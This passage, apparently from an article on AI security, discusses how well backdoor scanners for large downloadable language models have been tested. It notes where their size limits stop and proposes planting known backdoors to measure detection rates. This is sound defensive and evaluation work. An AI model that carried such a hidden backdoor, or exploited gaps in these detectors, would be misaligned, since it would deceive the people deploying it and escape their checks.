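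For the largest downloadable models, the problem is mostly a lack of tests. The Haystack scanner's tests stopped at 14 billion parameters and ToxScreen's at 70 billion. Weight analysis has become less accurate as models have grown, but this is an experimental finding about current methods, and nobody has proved that size alone hides a backdoor. A scanner that only runs the model should still be usable on a larger one, though it would need more compute. Someone with enough hardware could plant known backdoors in such a model and measure how many the scanner finds.
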